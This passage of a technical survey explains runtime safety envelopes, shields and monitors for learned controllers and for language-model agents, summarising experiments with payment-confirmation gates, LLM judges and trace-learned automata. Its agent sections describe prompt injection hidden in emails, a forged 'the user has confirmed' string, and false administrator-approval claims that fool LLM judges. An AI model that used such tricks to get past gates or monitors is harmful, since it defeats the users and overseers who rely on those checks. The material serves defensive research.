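Feng and colleagues use bounds that loosen with distance for quantities that vary from place to place, such as the slope of a railway track. If the car's braking rate could change by at most 0.02 per metre travelled, a bound of 4.76 would fall back to 4 after 38 metres, and the envelope would narrow again. A sudden patch of ice would violate that assumption too, so the car still needs a model monitor.

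They tested the method in simulation with three training runs per setting. Rewards are comparable only within a row:

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
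| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. With the fixed shield, the robot never learned to cross the river, because the shield had no information about where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, it learned to walk to the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. Shielding added less than 15 per cent to training time. The four case studies required proofs of 32 statements, 27 of which needed little or no human help. An experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. In every test, the simulator fitted the family of models that the proof covered.

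### Changing the equations and the proof together

Better bounds can't correct a model whose equations are wrong, such as one that treats a moving truck as stationary. Fulton and Platzer introduced *verification-preserving model updates* for this case in 2019. An update takes a model and the script that proves it safe, and produces a new model and a script that proves the new model safe.

One update in the library adds a disturbance, such as a difference of up to 1 metre per second squared between the commanded and actual acceleration. The control conditions follow from the equations and the safety rule, so they have to change too. For the car at 20 metres per second, the limit for accelerating rises from 42.8 to about 53.5 metres. The update also revises the proof script to match.

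Other updates insert measured values, replace worst-case bounds with closer approximations, or allow an obstacle that was modeled as stationary to move in a circle. The most ambitious update starts without a model and uses recorded runs and a safety rule to build a set of linear equations, a controller and a proof.

These calculations are slow, so engineers would normally do them before operation and give the car a list of candidate models. The car discards candidates that its observations contradict and takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. This works only if such an action always exists. For example, the truck may reverse into the stopped car under one candidate, while a cyclist may be standing behind the car under another. Neither staying put nor backing away is then safe under both candidates.

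Observations can also contradict every candidate model on the list. The published algorithm then no longer restricts the car, because any action counts as safe under an empty list. Engineers should add a rule that hands control to a fallback in that case.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration commands were multiplied by an unknown factor. The factor stayed constant within each of 1,000 training runs but could change between them. Justified Speculative Control had 204 crashes, while the method had none and earned more reward. The list of models included an accurate one, as the safety proof requires. However, the researchers translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the computer-checked proof doesn't cover the code they ran.

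### Repairing a specification when an assumption fails

*GR(1)* (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1) is a class of specifications that state what a system guarantees if its environment meets certain assumptions. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include rules for every step and goals that must be met again and again. An algorithm can compute a controller for a GR(1) specification in polynomial time, whereas the time needed for general linear temporal logic grows doubly exponentially.

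Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a mine pump as an example. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must stay off after a sensor detects methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined. The repair has four steps:

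1. A checker detects that an assumption has failed and pauses normal operation.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what just happened. They still allow everything they allowed before.
3. A second program checks whether any controller could still meet all the guarantees. If one could, the program computes a new shield.
4. If none could, the program finds a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until they are achievable.

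In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. Allowing the pump to run in methane would also have removed the contradiction. The researchers weakened the pumping rule instead because they judged an explosion to be worse than a flood, and that judgement can't be derived from the logic.

A pump that never ran would be safe from explosions but useless, so the specification also includes a progress goal, that high water always clears eventually. No controller can guarantee this if methane may stay forever. The check in step 3 revealed this, and the researchers added an assumption that methane repeatedly clears for two steps in a row, which is long enough to pump the water out. The new shield then blocks any action that would put the goal permanently out of reach, but it doesn't make the agent pursue the goal, so the agent may still never reach it.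 The methane assumption is a liveness property, so a checker can only warn that the gas is taking unusually long to clear.

They trained agents with the original assumption in force and then tested them in a mine where it could fail. The figures are averages, and a reward closer to zero is better:

| Controller | Runs that obeyed the repaired rules | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the original specification | 0% | −821 |
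| Computed from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learned, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learned, fixed shield with both original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Learned, shield repaired during operation | 100% | −765 |

The learned controller lost little reward with the repaired shield compared with the fixed one. However, the score measures compliance only with the repaired rules, so a repair that deleted too many rules would also score well.

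In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it began to fall by two units per step once it reached 48. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out and dropped the goals of rescuing divers at two depths, which were no longer achievable. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every test run with the original shield and in none with the repaired one. The average game score with the repaired shield was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that the researchers had repaired in advance and 20 to 22 for two learning methods that build the safety limit into training. There were five training runs for each, so the gap between 59 and 76 could be chance. A run counted as a success if the oxygen lasted, so the test doesn't show whether the submarine reached the remaining divers.

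A game can pause during a repair, but a moving car would need a fallback whose safety doesn't depend on the failed assumption. Georgescu and colleagues also expect the repair loop to become slow for large specifications.

### Retraining the network on rejected actions

When the description is adequate and the policy is at fault, engineers can use the monitor's log to find where the policy needs more training. In the original Simplex design, an unsafe command switches the learned controller off until somebody turns it back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a design that retrains the network while the fallback controller is in control.

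At each step, the network still proposes an action, but the system doesn't carry it out. A simulator calculates the state the action would have led to. If the fallback might not recover from that state, the action gets a large penalty. Otherwise, it gets the usual reward. The learning algorithm updates the network using these examples mixed with its original training data, which makes the changes more stable. The network takes over again once the system is well inside the safe region.

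In one test, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then ran each version of the network from the same 1,000 starting positions, without the fallback:

| Updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | −9,137 |
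| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | −684 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover met. After the first 20,000 updates, however, the network made fewer dangerous choices but earned less reward than before.

The other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its fallback can only switch the pump off, because an excessive dose can't be undone. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs at first and in none after 61 updates.

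On a pendulum task, networks that learned only from the safe replacement actions still made unrecoverable choices in every test run, while networks that learned from penalised unsafe actions made none. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) found a variant for a small electricity grid that requires no simulator. The network is penalised for the action that triggered the switch, then learns from what the fallback does. The benefit was comparable to that of simulating the network's own proposals.

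Engineers can also use a margin-based reward to correct a policy before the system reaches the envelope's boundary. If the envelope is a learned barrier, they may have to retrain it along with the policy, as Cao and colleagues did for an oscillator with a neural controller.

### Repairs that introduce new faults

The easiest way to stop false alarms is to widen the envelope. Suppose a car operates all summer with an envelope that requires it to leave 40 metres for stopping from 20 metres per second, and every alarm turns out to be false. The engineers reduce the requirement to 25 metres, which is correct for a dry road, but the summer's data gave them no evidence that the roads would stay dry. On the first wet day, the policy waits until the car is 25 metres from a truck ahead to brake, the monitor raises no alarm, and the car hits the truck at 12 metres per second.

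Selecting favourable measurements has the same effect. If engineers take 20 readings of a braking rate that is really 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest will typically be about 5.9. Using that figure would cut the required distance to 34 metres when the car needs 40. Feng and colleagues prevent this by hiding the measured values from the policy that chooses which measurements to combine, so it can use only information such as where and when the car took each reading. The system also can't reuse a reading in a later control period, since earlier readings influence where the car goes next. Engineers who adjust an envelope by hand can do the same by deciding which tests will count before they see the results.

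A repair can also fit a few incidents too closely. The rover's obstacles were in the same places during training, retraining and testing, so the improvement from 100 bad runs to 8 partly reflects how well the network learned one course. The researchers say it also copes well, though not perfectly, with other courses. Even the pancreas result, with no failures in 1,000 runs, is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, and that bound applies only to patients like the simulated ones. Engineers can reduce the risk of overfitting by keeping some recorded incidents out of the retraining data and testing the new network on them. A formal check of all states in the envelope is a stronger test where it is feasible. Such a check found thousands of counterexample regions in the driving network described earlier, which had passed all its test runs.

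Retraining also changes the network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the incident, so a million hours of safe driving by the old network does not establish that the new one is safe. Several kinds of monitor also become outdated. Boxes around normal activations describe the old network's neurons, and a conformal margin reflects the old forecasting errors. Cao and colleagues allow updates only between runs, because their monitor tests one fixed combination of policy and barrier.

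### What to verify again before redeployment

The checks to repeat depend on what the engineers changed:

| Change | Evidence that still applies | What to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter bound under a parametric proof | The proof | That the measurements meet its assumptions |
| New equations | Recorded runs and brake tests | The proof, the envelope, both kinds of monitor, the shield and the fallback |
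| New specification | The environment model, apart from the failed assumption | That some controller can meet the specification, that people accept any weaker guarantee, and the new shield |
| Retrained policy | An envelope and shield proved safe for any controller | Tests and proofs of the network itself, learned barriers, and monitors calibrated on the old network |

A shield proved safe for any controller is especially useful when the policy changes often, because the proof still holds after each change. The Neural Simplex Architecture can alter its network during operation only because its safety depends on a separately verified switch and fallback. The new policy may still do its job badly, so engineers need to test its performance and measure how often the fallback takes over. If they change both the model and the policy, they should test the two together, since each change can alter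 the situations the other has to handle.

Engineers can sometimes limit a repair to one place. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a system that meets a new, lasting obstacle, such as roadworks on a car's regular route. Their method draws a box around the obstacle and a margin beyond it, and keeps the old policy and barrier function everywhere else. Inside the box, it first adapts only the barrier. If that fails, it adjusts the policy and barrier together, and as a last resort retrains both for the box alone.

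The method then verifies the new barrier inside the box and every possible crossing of the box's border, in both directions. Safety on each side isn't enough, because the new policy might steer the car safely past the roadworks but leave the box at a speed that the old barrier doesn't cover.

On four test systems, each with five new obstacles, the method succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded it took 17.3 times as long on average. The local repairs reduced the policy's reward by 16.2 per cent. The method assumes that the equations of motion haven't changed. If they have, for example because the whole road has become slicker, the old barrier may be wrong outside the box too, and the engineers have to verify the whole barrier again.

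## Runtime envelopes for language-model agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to search a mailbox, edit a file or pay a bill. A program around the model, called the harness, runs each call and returns the result, then the model chooses its next call. The trace is the resulting sequence of messages, tool calls and results. An envelope for an agent specifies which calls it may make, in what order and with what data. Every call passes through the harness, so a shield there, which researchers often call a *gate*, can check each call before it takes effect.

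### What carries over from cars and robots

Engineers can compute a car's safe envelope from its equations of motion, but no equations predict what a stranger will do with an email that an agent sends. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that shields for reinforcement learning need a model of how the environment responds, and language-model agents usually lack one. An agent's envelope therefore mostly restricts the tool calls themselves, and people have to decide beforehand which calls would be harmful.

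Blocking an action is simpler for an agent than for a car. A car's shield has to act while the car can still stop, but an agent's shield can usually block an email without making matters worse. The exceptions are tasks that are risky to leave half done, such as changing a flight when the agent has cancelled the old one but not yet booked the replacement.

The idea of an operational design domain also applies to language-model agents. Bensalem and colleagues describe a service robot that a caregiver sends to three rooms. Software can compare the robot's plan with the instructions before it moves, but it needs current sensor data to detect that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and it must check the robot's speed during the journey to keep it safe. They conclude that no single layer of checks is enough. An agent that only handles appointments needs no speed check, but its information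 can still go out of date. In an example from *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), a calendar agent has to check a user's availability again just before it books a meeting.

### A payment rule as an automaton

The rule "confirm with the user before sending a payment" needs an automaton with two states, "waiting" and "confirmed". It starts in "waiting".

| State | Event | Verdict | Next state |
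|---|---|---|---|
| Either | The user confirms a recipient and amount | None needed | Confirmed, with these details stored |
| Waiting | The agent tries to send a payment | Block | Waiting |
| Confirmed | The agent tries to send a payment with other details | Block | Confirmed |
| Confirmed | The agent sends the payment with the stored details | Allow | Waiting |
| Either | The agent makes any other call | Allow | Unchanged |

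Suppose the user confirms a payment of £40 to Maya. If the agent tries to send her £400, the gate blocks the call. The gate allows a payment of £40 and then returns to "waiting", so it would block a second £40 payment. An automaton that tracked only the order of events would have allowed the £400 payment.

The confirmation has to come from the user. If the automaton accepted any text containing "the user has confirmed", a stranger could satisfy it by putting those words in an email. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that some rules about an agent's history depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write to.

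### Rules that leave something out

A rule can also be incomplete, like the car's specification that left out the cyclist. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that should answer emails from a certain sender unless they come from a no-reply address. If the agent reads an email it should answer, leaks a password and then replies, it has obeyed the rule. A stricter rule that allowed only reading and replying would block the leak if the leak required a separate tool call, but not if the agent put the password in the reply.

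For a general-purpose agent, the list of permitted calls has to change with the task. Sending money is appropriate if the user asks the agent to refund someone, but not if they ask for a summary of their inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system developed at Google in which a separate language model writes a new envelope for each request. This model reads only the request and the tools' documentation, so text hidden in an email can't change the envelope, even if it misleads the agent.

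If the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender in the past week's list, and only in an amount that appears there. The system compiles these rules into an automaton that stores the results of earlier calls. If the gate blocks a call, it returns feedback so the agent can try something else. When a request refers to an outside source, as in "complete the items on my to-do list", the system adds the rules for those items after the agent fetches the list.

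Tiffany and colleagues checked whether an agent fully controlled by an attacker could carry out an attack while staying within its envelope. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the content agents read, the envelopes ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of attacks. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62 to 85 per cent, about twice as many as simple lists of permitted tools did. The agents completed almost as many tasks with the envelopes as they did without restrictions.

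These envelopes have no proof that they match what the user meant, unlike a control envelope from a theorem prover. A vague request produces a wide envelope, which may permit harmful calls.

### What a gate can and cannot enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that must decide on each call before it takes effect. He first assumes that every condition in a rule has a reliable yes-or-no answer, and proves that a gate can then enforce the rule without ever interfering with a compliant run only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can detect when a call would break it.

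The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails this test. The gate has to allow the payment, because the agent might confirm it later. But the agent may never do so, and the gate can't reverse the payment. An enforcer that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would avoid the problem. The gate can enforce a rule that requires confirmation *before* the payment, as in the automaton above.

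Designers might also want a program that checks whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Ray proves that no algorithm can do this in general if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. An algorithm does exist for a restricted class of rules whose counters only go up. This class still covers useful rules, such as a daily limit on payments to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

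### Conditions that need a judge

An automaton can compare two amounts, but it can't determine whether a message discloses private information. For conditions like disclosure, the gate uses a *judge*, usually another language model, to score how likely a call is to break the rule, and blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold.

Ray had 23 judges score 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. The judges gave a random attacker's goal a higher score than a random user task between 66 and 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Larger models were not consistently better.

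He then used conformal calibration to set thresholds that would limit the share of missed violations. With a limit of 5 per cent, every judge's threshold was so low that the gate blocked everything. This was partly because each calibration set contained only half of the 35 violations, and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee 5 per cent without blocking everything. With a limit of 10 per cent, a gate using the model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions. The judges saw only the instructions, without the context of a real tool call, so their accuracy in operation could differ.

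Judges are also easy to mislead. Adding a short false claim of administrator approval to the text raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Ray also ran a small agent with two gates, in 949 simulated attacks each:

| Judge | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
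| 7 billion parameters, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger judge's improvement could be due to chance.

Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In a rerun of 389 matched cases, the gate with the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks, but another 5 succeeded only when the gate was on. With the larger judge, the gate prevented 29 attacks, and another 22 succeeded only when it was on. Some of these differences may come from ordinary variation between runs. Ray also proves that recorded runs without a gate can't generally predict how well a gate will work, because two agents may behave identically until the gate blocks a call, after which one stops and the other tries a different violation.

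### Actions that nobody can undo

A gate matters most for actions that nobody can undo. Barke and Murali distinguish violations that a run can recover from and violations that it can't. In one of their examples, an agent tries to refund an order before the customer has sent the item back. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent asks about the return instead. If the agent has already submitted an order or disclosed private information, later steps can't simply repair the run, so the system should stop, restart or call a human.

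Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three requirements for undoing an action completely. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post doesn't undo it, because people may already have read it. Restoring a file from a saved copy can also erase work a colleague did since.

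They sorted 536 tools into five classes. The mildest class (333 tools) is for calls that only read data, and the most severe (115 tools) includes any deliberate disclosure to outsiders. These labels are provisional. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 of his ratings matched the existing labels.

Their gate asks a human to approve any call in the three most severe classes. Replaying 1,209 harmless runs produced 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per run. A simpler gate that treated every change as risky produced 1,895, so the finer classes did not reduce interruptions. But in 29 runs with successful attacks, their gate would have requested approval for every harmful action, while the simpler one would have done so for only 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating a web visit as a possible leak once the agent had read data.

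Developers can make some actions reversible when they build the tool. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool first saves what it needs to reverse its action, such as a copy of a database it is about to delete. The system cannot reverse payments or external emails, so it delays them until other agents' work can no longer conflict with them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

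### Envelopes learned from past runs

Engineers can also learn what an agent normally does from its past runs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues did this for twelve public datasets in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026). They reduced each message to an activity, such as the name of the tool. Their automaton has a start state and one state per activity, with a transition wherever one activity directly followed another. For example, the run "user, search, edit, search, execute" produces a loop between "search" and "edit". They dropped most transitions that occurred only once.

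The automata had 7 to 43 states and could follow at least 99.7 per cent of the steps in new runs, on average. On the eight real datasets with recorded outcomes, they rejected at least 99.9 per cent of runs with shuffled steps. However, these automata can't enforce the payment rule, because their state depends only on the latest activity. If the agent checks a balance after the user confirms, the automaton no longer has a record of the confirmation.

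A run can also go badly while staying inside the learned envelope. The share of a run that the automaton could follow predicted failure no better than chance. Cho and colleagues predicted failure better using details such as how often the agent visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. The score below is the probability that their predictor ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. For ATBench, "failed" means unsafe.

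| Dataset | States | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench (safety of agent runs) | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet (desktop computer use) | 25 | 0.890 |
| SWE-agent (software repair) | 25 | 0.799 |

The number of states doesn't explain the differences, since three of these automata have 25 states but score from 0.799 to 0.903. A good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about performance on another.

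These scores also come from complete runs, whereas a monitor has to decide before the run ends. On SWE-agent, a monitor that looked for repetitive behaviour raised its alarms about a third of the way through. It caught 95.5 per cent of the failures, and 85.9 per cent of its alarms were correct. But 84.3 per cent of all runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been correct almost as often. The figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84 per cent of the successful runs.

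The automata seem to still work when the language model changes. In three customer-service datasets, a single automaton could follow every run by each of four models, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of steps more than the model does. Failure predictors transferred less well, and their average score fell from 0.877 on the model they were trained on to 0.786 on the others.

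### Betting on whether a run will fail

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, try to limit how often a monitor stops a run that would have succeeded. Their method learns combinations of warning signs from past runs, such as an agent repeating an action that then fails. Successful runs contain some of these signs too, so the method accumulates evidence over many steps, much like the tests for an incorrect environment model. Each step multiplies the evidence by

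e^(λ*X*) / (1 − *p* + *p*e^λ),

where *X* is 1 if the monitor sees a warning sign and 0 otherwise, *p* is a reference rate learned from past runs, and λ is the size of the bet. In their experiment, *p* was 0.78 and λ about 0.328. A step with a warning sign therefore multiplied the evidence by 1.065, and a step without one multiplied it by 0.768. The system stopped a run when the evidence reached 100, which takes at least 73 steps.

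The guarantee limits the probability of stopping a successful run and the probability of missing a failing one. It holds if future successful runs are exchangeable with past successful runs, future failures are exchangeable with past failures, and removing one run from the training data would rarely change the monitor's behaviour much. The runs need not be independent, and the same runs can be used for both learning and calibration.

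With a threshold of 100, the system may stop more than 1 per cent of good runs, because the bound on that share also has to allow for errors in what the monitor learned. The training data contained only 34 successful runs. With so few, the paper's simplified formula would give a bound of at least 36 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, even if the monitor were perfectly stable.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, using the small model Ministral 3 8B. Without the monitor, the agent solved 22 tasks. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, which reduced token use by 34 per cent. The success rate among runs it allowed to finish was 21.6 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent without the monitor, but the agent solved three fewer tasks.

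### What agents' own checks miss

An agent can also write its own monitor. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agents that write a program for a task and leave it to run unattended. The agents also wrote checks meant to detect when the program's assumptions no longer held. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure whenever the program lost more than half its performance.

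The table gives results for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's successes fall below half their usual number. The general monitor learns the normal range of recorded measurements from 20 ordinary runs.

| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seaquest* (submarine game) | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
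| *Kangaroo* (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Adjusting server capacity | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld (daily reports from apps) | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| *Craftax* (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In *Seaquest*, one program checked that reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and raised no alarm. The outcome rule avoids this problem, but it works only if the program can observe whether it has succeeded, and the AppWorld programs had no way to check whether their reports were correct.

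The general monitor often reacted to harmless changes. In the first three tasks, it raised alarms in 52 to 69 per cent of the changed cases where the program still worked. In *Craftax*, it raised alarms on 68 per cent of days with no change.

Across *Seaquest*, server capacity and AppWorld, 169 failures raised no alarm. Once someone called Codex back, it repaired 161 of them without being told what had changed.

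An incomplete instruction caused part of the problem. When the researchers told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, the share of failures that new programs missed fell from 69 to 6 per cent in *Seaquest* and from 95 to 0 per cent in AppWorld. Three open-weight models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed 84 to 100 per cent of failures. The researchers tested this change only in those two tasks. The original miss rates are also uncertain, because there were few programs and many failures came from the same changes. For *Kangaroo*, the 95 per cent interval runs from 13 to 91 per cent.

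In simulated ten-day deployments, the *Seaquest* programs that failed achieved 35 per cent of their normal performance if the agent was never called. Their own checks raised this to 46 per cent, and the general monitor raised it to 81 per cent. With the programs' own checks, perfect repairs would have added only about one percentage point, because those checks so often did not call the agent.
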